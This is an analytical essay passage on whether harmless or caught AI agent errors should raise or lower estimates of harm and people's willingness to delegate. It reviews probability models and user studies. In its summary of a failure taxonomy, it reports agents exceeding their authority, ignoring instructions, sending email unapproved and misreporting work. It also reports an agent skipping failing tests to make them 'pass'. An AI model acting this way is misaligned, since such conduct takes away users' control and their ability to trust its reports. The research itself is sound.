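Now suppose the developer of the new agent hasn't looked at the logs and knows only that the last task did no harm. She can't tell whether the agent worked correctly or the safeguard prevented harm, so she can reasonably average over both possibilities and lower her estimate of expected harm from 1.0% to 0.98%. If she later finds a blocked deletion in the log, she should raise her estimate to 1.6%, even though the outcome of the task hasn't changed.

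The multiplication can also mislead her. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn that it is unrealistic to assume two software channels doing the same job fail independently. An agent and its safeguard may likewise fail on the same tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the agent's error rate is 1% and the safeguard would catch 95% of errors. On hard tasks, the error rate is 9% and the safeguard would catch 65%. Averaged over tasks, the figures are again 5% and 80%, but harm occurs in 1.6% of tasks, not the 1.0% she would get by multiplying, because most errors occur where the safeguard is weakest. A safeguard that has caught several easy errors therefore deserves less credit than the count suggests.

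### After a repair or a change of model

The model assumes that the next task resembles the last one, but a repair can make the agent less likely to err. Suppose the developer of the new agent traces its caught error to a wrong setting and corrects it. If she is certain that this removes the cause, she can leave the error out of the agent's record and still count the catch in the safeguard's record. Expected harm is then 5% × 16.7%, or 0.83%, which is lower than before the error or after a clean task. If the repair does nothing, expected harm is still 1.6%. She should be less worried than she was before the error only if she is more than about 78% sure that the repair works.

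Even that calculation assumes that a failed repair leaves things no worse. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues examine how far an old system's record supports claims about its successor when an assessor is only partly confident that the new system is at least as good. They look for the worst case consistent with that confidence. If the old failure rate is p and the confidence is k, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as 1−(1−p)k. With an old rate of 5% and 90% confidence, the limit is 14.5%, because the worst case assigns the remaining 10% probability to a new system that fails every time. They accept that such results can be too cautious to use directly, but recommend them as a check on how optimistic other estimates are.

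An assessor who is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one can still trust it too much. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to start from everything the assessor believed about the old system and then update on the new one's clean runs, though this seems cautious. Suppose an old agent was equally likely to be a good one that errs on 1% of tasks or a bad one that errs on 50%, and its replacement completes 10 tasks without an error. Under the old beliefs, a bad agent would almost certainly have failed by now, so the estimated error rate falls to 1.1%. But the replacement might be a bad agent improved only enough to err on 10% of tasks, and such an agent would often complete 10 tasks cleanly. Using 10% instead of 50% for the bad case gives an estimate of 3.5%.

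*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that calibration and safety have improved noticeably across model generations, but consistency has improved little. An agent can also become less reliable without a change of model, as people migrate databases and alter the tools it depends on. Developers can roughly allow for such changes by shrinking the old counts. If the developer replaces the well-known agent and thinks its 1,000 tasks provide only as much evidence about the new model as 20 tasks would, Beta(50,950) becomes Beta(1,19). With the untested safeguard, a caught error then raises expected harm from 2.5% to 3.2%, whereas for the old model the same error would have lowered expected harm to 1.7%.

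### When the next task is harder to undo

A safeguard's record applies only to the kinds of errors it can handle. A backup that restores deleted tables can't recall an email. If the new agent's next task is to write to customers and nobody checks the messages, c is zero and expected harm equals the error rate. After the caught error, that rate is 9.5%, about six times the expected harm for another database task. The well-known agent's catch offers no reassurance for such a task, where its expected harm would be 5.1%. Each error may also do more harm, which the error rate doesn't measure.

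In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set out three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or user must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. They drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they judged 115 irreversible. These labels are tentative. When one author reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched, and most of the others were more pessimistic.

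They also tested some common ways of undoing an agent's work. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit, but it also erased another person's later edits in all eight tests that included them. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. A developer who counted these restorations as successes would overestimate c, because they caused new damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that the ability to roll back an agent's decisions is rare and the ability to undo outside effects such as payments is rarer.

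Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, describes the same problem in hospitals. Nurses have often seen breaches of infection control that infected nobody, and many conclude that breaches are usually harmless. That conclusion may be reasonable for the infections they have seen, but it becomes life-threatening when a patient has Ebola.

### Are near misses warnings only in hindsight?

Sandman also questions whether safety professionals are right to treat every near miss as a warning. After a serious accident, investigators look for earlier near misses and almost always find some. Nobody compiles a similar list when no accident follows. He asks whether a tank that exploded had more near misses than the tanks that didn't. Without that comparison, its near misses may look like warnings only because people know what happened next. He adds that safety professionals are prone to a form of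 the gambler's fallacy, believing that a run of near misses means an accident is overdue. Other people make the opposite error and assume that the run will continue.

Sandman thinks safety professionals and most other people interpret near misses differently because they know different things. Safety professionals think they know what share of near misses turn into accidents, so they take more near misses to mean more accidents to come. Most other people don't know that share, so they take each harmless near miss as evidence that such events rarely do harm. Sandman considers this rational.

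The model supports part of this argument. Someone who doesn't know c should revise it after a caught error, and enough catches can justify a great deal of trust. If the new agent did another 2,000 tasks and made 100 errors, all of them caught, expected harm would fall to about 0.05%. But people need to know how often tasks end in harm, which depends on the number of errors as well as the share that do damage. A caught error can make it more credible that such errors rarely do damage and still raise the expected harm from the next task. The new agent's first caught error lowered the share from 20% to 16.7% but raised expected harm from 1.0% to 1.6%.

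The developer can calculate the rise to 1.9% after a lucky error before any accident has happened, so the warning doesn't depend on hindsight either. It also doesn't require her to believe that harm is overdue, because the error changed her estimate of a rate, not the actual odds on the next task. More than 98% of such warnings will still be followed by a task that does no harm. If she calls those warnings false alarms, she is judging them by their outcomes.

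Sandman's question about the tanks also applies to agents. Suppose half of all agents are careful and err on 2% of tasks, while the other half are careless and err on 10%. An error is then five times as likely to come from a careless agent, so seeing one raises the chance that the agent is careless from one in two to five in six. If both kinds erred equally often and differed only in how much damage their errors did, an error would not help us tell which kind of agent made it. To find out which case is closer to the truth, we have to count the errors of agents that never go on to do harm as well as those of agents that do.

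Even a full count could mislead if people act on the warnings. The National Academies Press summary of a talk by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford professor of management science and engineering, describes cases in which people ignored early signs and catastrophes followed, and others in which people recognized the signs and may have avoided a disaster. If a developer removes an agent's access to the live database after an error that happened to do no harm, later months without harm aren't evidence that the error was a false alarm.

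## Do people delegate more after an AI agent's harmless error?

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied how an AI agent's error ended and then measured what people delegated to the agent next. Such an experiment might show every participant an agent deleting the wrong database table, randomly vary whether anyone was using that table, and then let participants choose whether to give the agent another job. The closest experiment used a simpler automated aid, and most evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts of failures.

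This gap is part of a larger one in research on agent failures. Mittal and colleagues, at Microsoft and Georgia Tech, looked for research on 23 kinds of agent failure and found 214 items, such as influential papers, benchmarks and workshops. Only 20 dealt with agents that act for a user and judged them by that user's expectations.

### When an automated aid errs harmlessly

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) begin *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* with an imaginary case in which a diagnostic system wrongly tells two men that they have a very low risk of colon cancer. One, a hypochondriac with good insurance, insists on an examination anyway, which saves his life. The other is not examined and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake with both men, so they have the same reason to trust it less.

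To see whether people reason this way, the researchers showed 75 adults a series of pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two images they had seen before, read an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

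In the relevant trials, a participant first chose the right image and the aid then recommended the wrong one. Trust fell by an average of 3.7 points when participants kept their own answer and 5.0 points when they switched to the wrong one. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers compared trials from the same people. They call it outcome bias because the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases.

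Participants still trusted the aid somewhat less after a caught error, though the good outcome made the drop smaller. If they had counted the caught error as a success, their trust should have risen, as it did by 1.2 points when they and the aid were both right from the start. Dillon and Tinsley's participants, by contrast, rated a lucky manager about as highly as a successful one.

Participants determined the outcome of each error by keeping or changing their answer, which weakens the comparison. Someone who follows the aid's advice probably trusts it more at that moment, and so has more trust to lose. They may also resent the aid for leading them to change a right answer. Either could produce the gap without outcome bias.

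Participants caught these errors too, using their own memory. A participant could be right by luck after a wrong recommendation only by choosing the wrong image, seeing the aid agree, and switching anyway. Only one person ever did this. The experiment measured trust but not delegation, because the aid made a recommendation in every trial and participants could not stop using it.

Trust and delegation are related, at least for simpler decisions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people with stronger beliefs in an AI's accuracy were more likely to delegate decisions to it. If users of agents behave similarly, a caught error should slightly reduce delegation by lowering trust. But the relationship was weakest in a visual task where people already delegated a lot, so a small loss of trust may have little effect on delegation once someone relies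 on a system.

### What users complain about

The largest collection of AI agent failures comes from Reddit posts gathered by Mittal and colleagues. They searched eight communities for posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, in which an agent handled a task in a way its user had not expected. They first sorted 120 of these posts, 15 from each community, into categories. A language model then searched larger samples for kinds of failure that the categories missed, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions until no new kinds appeared. The final taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups and is named MANDATE after the groups' initials.

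| Group | Share of 6,623 reported failures | Example from a user's account |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | An agent stuck in a loop tries to stop itself 294 times |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | An agent connected to Gmail claims that it can't send email |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | An agent with an advisory role starts rewriting the document |
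| Social norm violation | 6.8% | An agent agrees eagerly with all feedback |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | An agent reveals customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Told to make failing tests pass, an agent marks them to be skipped |

A language model also did the final count. In a check against 95 posts that two researchers had labeled by hand, 95% of the failures the model reported were correct, averaged across categories, but it found only 66% of those the researchers had found. The posts therefore probably contain more than 6,623 failures.

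Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of monthly reports, while termination and resource failures became more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions, so users now give them larger jobs, which can waste more. If so, people have been delegating more while still encountering failures, but better models could explain that even if near misses had no effect.

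The categories describe what the agent did, not the outcome. The language model was told that a failure could count even if the task succeeded, and that a poor result alone was not a failure. This avoids outcome bias in the classification, but the same category can contain caught, reverted, lucky and harmful errors, so we can't tell from the counts how many did no lasting damage.

### Experienced failures and imagined ones

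Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant considered five of the 23 categories, which gave 365 sets of ratings. For each category, participants read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words, and said whether they had experienced such a failure. They then rated, on five-point scales, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterward.

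Participants rated failures they had experienced as less serious, and these failures deterred them less from delegating. They had experienced the failure in 187 of the 365 cases. In 114 they had not but found it plausible, and in the other 64 they didn't think it would happen in their work. Compared with participants who had experienced a failure, those who found it plausible rated their willingness to delegate 0.87 points lower and the failure's severity 0.60 points higher, after adjusting for differences between participants and between categories. The gaps were larger for participants who thought the failure wouldn't happen to them, at 0.98 and 0.84 points.

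A near-miss effect could produce this pattern. People who still use agents after a failure probably suffered no ruinous damage from it, and that experience may make the next failure seem less threatening. Near misses had a similar effect in the hurricane experiments.

Many failures also seem to have made little impression on participants. When Mittal and colleagues first asked for an example of something going wrong, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned an agent that flattered or apologized excessively, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated this failure said they had experienced it. A failure that people recall only when reminded probably doesn't serve as a warning. But people fail to recall many things without a cue, and forgetting a failure doesn't necessarily mean that it reassured them.

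### Other explanations for the 0.87-point gap

The survey recruited current agent users, so it excluded anyone who had quit after a failure. Such people may well exist, since Freel et al. (2025) cite research suggesting that failures can damage users' confidence beyond repair. Relatively few of them would be enough to remove the gap. Suppose that people who kept using agents after a failure rate their willingness at 4, while those who quit would have rated it at 1. If 29 of every 100 people who experienced a failure had quit, the average for all 100 would be 3.13, which is lower than 4 by the full 0.87-point gap.

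The two groups also answered different questions. Participants who had experienced a failure described the most recent one, then rated how serious "the failure" was and how likely they "were" to delegate similar tasks afterward. The others rated how serious this type of failure "would" be and how likely they "would" be to delegate. The first group was recalling an incident and their reaction to it, perhaps months later and knowing that they had gone on using agents, while the second was predicting their reaction to something unfamiliar. People may overestimate how strongly they would react, in which case the gap could appear even if failures did not change anyone's willingness to delegate.

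The researchers also did not vary the harm. In one published scenario, the agent edits files outside its assigned folder, but the user quickly notices and reverts the changes. In another, it runs a command that wipes a live database, and the user loses everything. These scenarios illustrate different categories of error, so comparing them would not separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of the error type. Participants with experience rated their own incidents, which could have been milder than the scenarios the others had just read.

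Mittal and colleagues point to the description-experience gap from research on risky choices. People give more weight to a risk when they learn about it from a description than from experience. One reason is that a few personal experiences often don't include a rare disaster, while a description can. For example, someone may watch an agent overstep five times without ever seeing it lose data. This resembles the near-miss effect but is distinct from it. In the hurricane experiments, people read about the near miss and still took fewer precautions, so the gap can't explain that result, though it could explain why people would delegate more after an agent's harmless errors.

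Heavy use might also cause both the experience of failures and the willingness to delegate. A programmer who gives an agent ten jobs a day will see more failures than one who gives it ten a month, and is also more likely to keep delegating. The statistical analysis accounted for some participants being more willing to delegate in general, but not for one person's willingness varying by task, as with someone who constantly delegates coding but would never let an agent handle email.

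The survey's written answers, in which participants described failures they had experienced, could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could sort the failures into caught, reverted, lucky and harmful errors and compare the ratings for each group. The outcomes would still not be randomly assigned, and people who had quit would still be missing, but everyone in the comparison would have answered the same questions about a real event.

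### Delegating again with more checks

Willingness to delegate again doesn't necessarily mean that someone feels safe. P034, a participant in Mittal and colleagues' study, described an agent that had gone beyond its task. The participant listed everything it had changed, discarded all of it and made the intended fix by hand. P034 rated this reverted error only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. But they also began to state the limits of each task explicitly, added an automatic check, and started reading every change before accepting it instead of relying on the agent's summary.

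P053's agent kept expanding a design beyond what the job needed. The participant stopped it and never merged its work into the project, which makes this a caught error. They rated it not at all serious and were extremely likely to delegate again. They now make the agent agree on the scope before it writes any code, limit its time and attempts, and require approval before it takes on more. Mittal and colleagues remark that neither severity rating reflects how much work the participant threw away.

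Both people seem undeterred from delegating in the future, but they seem to treat the error as a warning when it comes to supervision. This is close to the response the probability model supports after a caught error, which is to keep the safeguard even if the agent continues working with it in place.

The near-miss experiments on hurricanes measured precautions, such as buying insurance or leaving before a storm. Checking an agent's commands is a similar precaution, while delegating to it again is more like continuing to live on the coast. The developer at the online shop could give the agent the next clean-up and read each command before it runs, or she could let it run the commands unchecked. Only the second would suggest that the last error had left her feeling too safe, but a question about willingness to delegate would not distinguish between them.

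In the study by Mittal and colleagues, the most common longer-term change that participants described was giving the agent different instructions (36%). When an agent had exceeded its authority, people tended to suggest changing its permissions, and when it had misrepresented its work, they tended to suggest checking by hand. Participants who had experienced a failure leaned toward new instructions and more checking, while those imagining one were more likely to suggest changing permissions.

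New instructions are a weak precaution, because agents don't always follow them. Ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common category in the Reddit reports, at 13.0%. A login that can't delete live tables will stop the next deletion even if the agent misreads its instructions. Experienced users may have good practical reasons to prefer a quick change of wording, but they may also be choosing an easier precaution because the last failure did them little harm. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

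### Whether the extra checking lasts

The new habits that P034 and P053 described are also self-reports, and nobody observed whether they kept them. Evidence from automated driving suggests that supervision can fade quickly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had people make three drives in a simulator, and the automation failed during the last one. Drivers' trust fell immediately after the failure and fully recovered over time, while their monitoring rose as soon as the failure began and fell again as soon as it ended. Measuring only trust or only monitoring would have missed this difference. Supervising an agent is different from supervising a car, however, because a driver can see the road, while a user often has to open a log to find out what the agent has done.

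Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found signs of a similar revival of attention among users of generative AI. Several of the 12 regular users they interviewed had noticed only when something went wrong that they weren't checking properly. One, who had received a citation to a nonexistent article, said the failure "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. The researchers could not tell whether the renewed attention outlasts the immediate problem.

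They then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants easily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

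These results suggest that supervision is harder to measure than delegation, because a user may spend longer reviewing an agent's work after a harmless error without becoming more likely to find the next one. The experiment compared different kinds of faulty code, so it doesn't show whether catching one fault improves checking on a later task.

### Regretting an action that turned out well

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found that people complain about an agent's unauthorized actions even when it does them well. This means people do not judge agents only by results. In the study, released in July 2026, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They completed five tasks: finding a tuition deadline, drafting and sending an email to a professor, comparing internship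 offers, planning a schedule, and checking which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, they rated the agent on several five-point scales.

The agent sent the email without first showing it to the participants. They rated the result 3.70 for success on average, but their trust in the agent was 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 on the other tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting was 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 on the other tasks. All 20 participants mentioned in written comments that it had sent the email without asking. P3 called this risky but added that the agent "did a good job with the information provided."

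Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently, but regrets that it acted without explicit permission. A milder form occurred in the scheduling task, where 8 of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for, even though the schedule was useful.

Participants objected even though they knew the email had gone to a test account and not to a real professor. Another participant, P18, had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have paused, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." This is a vulnerable reading of an event that ended well, since P18 was thinking about the email that might have gone out instead.

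The study therefore counts against pure outcome bias, in which people would judge the agent only by the result, but it is consistent with a partial bias like the one Baron and Hershey measured. No participant saw the email cause trouble, so we don't know how much stronger the regret would have been if it had. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, while the others averaged at least 4.30, so some of the lost trust may have come from a poorer email rather than the missing permission.

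All participants did the tasks in the same order and with the same agent, whose design let it send messages without a preview. It is also debatable whether sending an email counts as an agent error when the task was to draft and send one. Participants objected that the agent didn't pause before sending, which in Mittal and colleagues' taxonomy would be a failure to ask before a hard-to-reverse step.

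Pochampally and colleagues think the email caused such a reaction because it was irreversible and someone else could see it. The submission task had higher stakes, but trust there averaged 3.80, and participants could check the agent's advice before acting on it. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, so their results can't show which difference mattered.

Despite their regret, none of the 20 participants ruled out using the agent again at the end, although 9 would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. They strongly agreed that they would use it in future with the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5) and that they preferred to approve important actions (4.60). Like P034 and P053, they would keep delegating, but on stricter terms.

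The students' ratings also suggest that wanting to approve an action differs from wanting to watch the agent. The email task scored 2.60 for required supervision, not significantly higher than the 2.05 to 2.35 for the other tasks, but it scored far higher for wanting approval. The students mainly wanted the agent to stop before sending anything. The study had only 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in supervision.

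### What a direct test would have to measure

An experiment could use the shop's tables. Participants would all own some of the data and know what share of the tables was in use. One group would see the agent complete a job correctly. The other groups would see it delete a random table, which would turn out to be either abandoned or in use. Comparing the two deletion groups would test for outcome bias, because the error is equally strong evidence against the agent in both cases. Comparing the harmless deletion with the correct job would test for a near-miss effect. If people delegated as much after the harmless deletion as after the correct job, they would be ignoring evidence that the agent errs. If they delegated more, the error would have reassured them.

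Caught and reverted errors would need a separate comparison, in which every group already knows that the safeguard has passed a test.

The experiment should record what people do after the error, because their predictions of their own behavior may be wrong. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of hypothetical everyday scenarios, warns that preferences may change when users experience real errors, and calls for long-term research on whether they keep the same limits on an AI's authority after failures. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes a suitable interface, which lets researchers see when users perform an operation themselves and when they delegate it to an agent. The operations range from reading a record, which is harmless, to deleting one, which is hard to undo. Researchers could also record whether participants inspect the agent's commands, restrict its login or turn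 off a confirmation step.

Such a test would need many more people than the existing studies of agents had. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, how an error ended changed trust by 1.3 points, while the standard deviation of individual participants' changes in trust was about 4.5 points. If an agent's error had an effect of the same relative size and each participant saw only one ending, researchers would need about 190 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 participants in total, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 in their experiment, and Mittal and colleagues had 73.

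## When do visible AI errors make people delegate less?

Without a direct test, the best reason to think that even a harmless error will put users off comes from experiments on simpler algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the effect its name, reports five studies with 2,367 participants. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet money on it than people who hadn't, even though its forecasts were better than their own.

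### The original experiments

In the first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict the percentile ranks of real business school students among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the right answer after each. A second group saw the model's predictions and the right answers, and a third did both. A fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each counted prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

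Participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 40 percentage points between people who saw both forecasters and people who never saw the model, assuming that 30% to 70% of the two groups combined chose the model. The same calculation gives about 23 points in the fourth study, where people bet on either the model or another participant, and 12 to 16 points in two studies where they ranked US states by airline passengers.

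Participants who saw only their own errors were not significantly less likely to bet on themselves, although those errors were larger on average than the model's. Of the people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 without practice and 2.49 after people had watched it, while confidence in their own predictions hardly changed.

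The practice errors were harmless in the sense that they cost participants no money, yet people still delegated less to the model after seeing them. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that users will overlook harmless errors. But the errors also gave participants reason to expect losses once money was at stake. The model would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so fewer than one in five of its predictions were close enough to earn money. An AI agent that errs on 5% of tasks would give its user far less reason to doubt it.

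Some of the lost confidence was also justified. In the larger airline study, participants without practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could place only 6. Those who had watched it expected 15, which was still too many. Many of them still made the mistake of betting on themselves, although they expected to get only 9 exactly right. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had watched it chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

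### Obvious mistakes and the power to correct them

Researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, which it did not test. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point this out in *Algorithm appreciation*, where they argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. In a meta-analysis, Li finds that reluctance to accept AI is small and decreasing, and calls for research on agents in particular. Neither result contradicts the effect of seeing an error, because people who welcome an algorithm at first can still stop using it after watching it fail.

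How easily people can spot a mistake seems to matter as much as how wrong it is. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. These mistakes put participants off more than equally wrong ones that were harder to spot. This held for both a predictive model and a large language model doing a reasoning task.

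In two of these experiments, participants avoided a person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm. That conflicts with the 2015 results and with *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021), which found that people lose more trust in algorithms than in humans after seeing them err. The disagreement makes little difference to someone deciding whether to use an agent again, because an obvious mistake counts against the agent on either account. Deleting the wrong database table is a very obvious mistake if the developer notices it.

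Participants in the 2015 experiments could not adjust the model's forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could change its forecasts, even slightly. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) reduced the aversion by highlighting that algorithms can learn. This may address one of the 2015 participants' real objections, since they had rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes. Sun (2020) similarly reports, on a conference poster, that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, but trust recovered when both they and the algorithm could learn from their errors.

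Users of AI agents usually have more control than the participants in these experiments had. They can rewrite the instructions, narrow the agent's access or discard its work. These options might keep them delegating after an error that would have made them stop using a fixed formula, but this is an inference because none of the experiments tested that much control.

### Severity, timing and a good ending

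In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants saw a long run of large and small misses. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of a single error. Its 364 participants each watched an AI system classify 14 images, either as a military operator looking for security risks or as a moderator protecting children on social media. Some participants saw no error. For the rest, the system wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had judged beforehand which false alarms were severe. Afterward, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

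| Type of error or its position | Average trust (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Mild error at the end | 3.35 |
| Severe error at the end | 2.72 |
| Any error at the beginning | 3.11 |
| Any error at the end | 3.01 |

A severe error on the last image reduced trust the most. In the military setting, trust after such an error was 0.85 points lower than among participants who saw no errors, and 0.91 points lower than among those who saw a mild error last. Trust in that setting was therefore about the same whether participants saw a mild error last or no errors. In the social media setting, no two conditions differed significantly.

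When the error came first, the sequence ended with 13 correct answers in a row. Some participants in the social media setting said this won them over, and one wrote that the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Military participants were less forgiving of a severe first error. One acknowledged the later correct answers but wrote that this "doesn't mean anything," because the system could still make substantial mistakes. On average, ending with correct answers made a difference of only a tenth of a point. The significant comparisons that Freel and colleagues list don't include the cleanest test, between a severe error at the start and a severe error at the end.

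They warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging an AI's outputs so that good ones come last. The same order can occur unplanned when an agent makes a harmless error. If the agent deletes a table, restores it and then completes the job, the user's last impression is of competent work.

The false alarms in this experiment did no damage, and participants never learned what would have happened next. They responded to the harm they could imagine. One participant wrote that the mistake "could have ended lives," which is a vulnerable reading of an event that hurt no one. This suggests that the severity of potential harm can reduce trust even when no harm occurs. The effect was small. The researchers report that severity accounted for 4% of the variation in trust not explained by the other factors, but their test statistic implies only about 1%. They also measured only trust, so we can't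 tell from the results whether anyone would have stopped using the system.

### Losses that arrive late

Participants who see the right answer next to each prediction know at once when an algorithm is wrong, but users of agents often have to work this out from a result that depends on many steps. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this situation with a naval strategy game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each player decided how many of their five aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser made recommendations about defense and another about attack. Players saw their final score only after the game ended. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games and earned between $15 and $25 depending on their results.

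Players changed their strategy more after losses than after wins, especially if they had been playing aggressively. They shifted further toward cautious play after a score of −4 or worse than after a score of 4 or better. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included narrower results, comparing all scores of −1 or worse with all scores of 1 or better. Players who were already cautious mostly kept the same strategy, whatever the score.

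Many of the changes also seem not to have addressed the cause of the loss. The best results came from sending out defensive aircraft late and gradually, but the defense adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. The other adviser covered attacks, whose timing mattered less. Yet after a loss, players who kept the same defense often delayed their attacks. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong agent.

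The researchers inferred blame from how people played and did not analyze the questionnaires in which players assessed each adviser. Players who had defended as the adviser recommended also changed strategy often after a loss, so they still blamed it to some extent. The games' difficulty followed a set order and affected both the score and the next game, which could explain some of the changes. With 26 players, the lack of a clear difference after narrow results is weak evidence that small losses have no effect.

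If people revise how they work with AI mainly when they lose something, they have little reason to do so after a harmless error. The developer whose agent deletes an abandoned table has lost nothing, so she may keep the same login, instructions and checking habits. If a later deletion destroys data she needs, she might correct whichever part of the setup comes to mind first, such as the wording of the last instruction, and leave the login unchanged. Both predictions extend the game's results to a setting that nobody has tested.

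The practice errors in *Algorithm Aversion* were also harmless, but people did react to them. Participants there saw every error next to the right answer, while the players could only infer from their score that something had gone wrong. A user can therefore react to a harmless error, but only if something other than a loss reveals it.

### How far a lower opinion carries

An error on one kind of task can also affect what people delegate on another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 participants worked with one simulated AI assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each of ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and some of their pay depended on the results. They then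 saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, whether or not they had delegated, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

People carried their opinion of the AI from one task into the next. If they finished a task rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher, they started the next one rating it about 3 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. A 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy went with 17% to 20% higher odds of delegating on the next trial, while greater confidence in their own ability went with lower odds.

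These averages give a rough idea of how much one visible error would matter. Suppose an error should lower a user's estimate of an agent's accuracy by 10 points. She would lower it by about 5, and if she had been delegating 60% of the time, she would now delegate about 58%. On a new kind of task, her estimate would be only 1.5 points lower, and her delegation would fall by less than one percentage point. Both effects on delegation are much smaller than the 40-point gap in the first study of algorithm aversion.

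The two results are compatible because the participants faced different kinds of choices. Participants in the airline study also revised their beliefs too little, since they still expected more than twice as many exact answers as the model could give. But they made a single irreversible choice after watching a series of errors, whereas users in the multi-task experiment could decide again on every trial. A small loss of confidence can change an all-or-nothing choice while having little effect on a series of small ones. Delegating to an agent is usually more like a series of small choices, although a company deciding whether to buy an agent faces something closer to a single all-or-nothing choice.

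An error may also affect how people treat other systems. The same paper cites work by Richardson and colleagues, who found a "one bad apple" effect in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. If harmless errors have this effect too, measuring only delegation to the agent that erred would understate the total drop in delegation.

### Which conditions favor reassurance or withdrawal

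The near-miss experiments predict that harmless agent errors will reassure users, while the experiments on visible AI errors mostly predict that users will delegate less. The two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect that matters for agents.

| Research | Who or what acted | Did the error cost participants anything? | Could they repair it? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
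| Near-miss experiments | A mission manager, the participant or a storm | No | No | Ratings of a manager; choices about risk and precautions |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | A statistical model | No, but it foretold lost bonuses | No | Confidence; one bet with real money |
| Freel and colleagues | An image classifier | No | No | Trust |
| Parakh and Feigh | The participant, with two AI advisers | Yes, in score and pay | Only by playing differently later | Changes of strategy |
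| *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* | An AI assistant, when the participant delegated | Sometimes | No, but they could answer the next question themselves | Beliefs; repeated choices to delegate |

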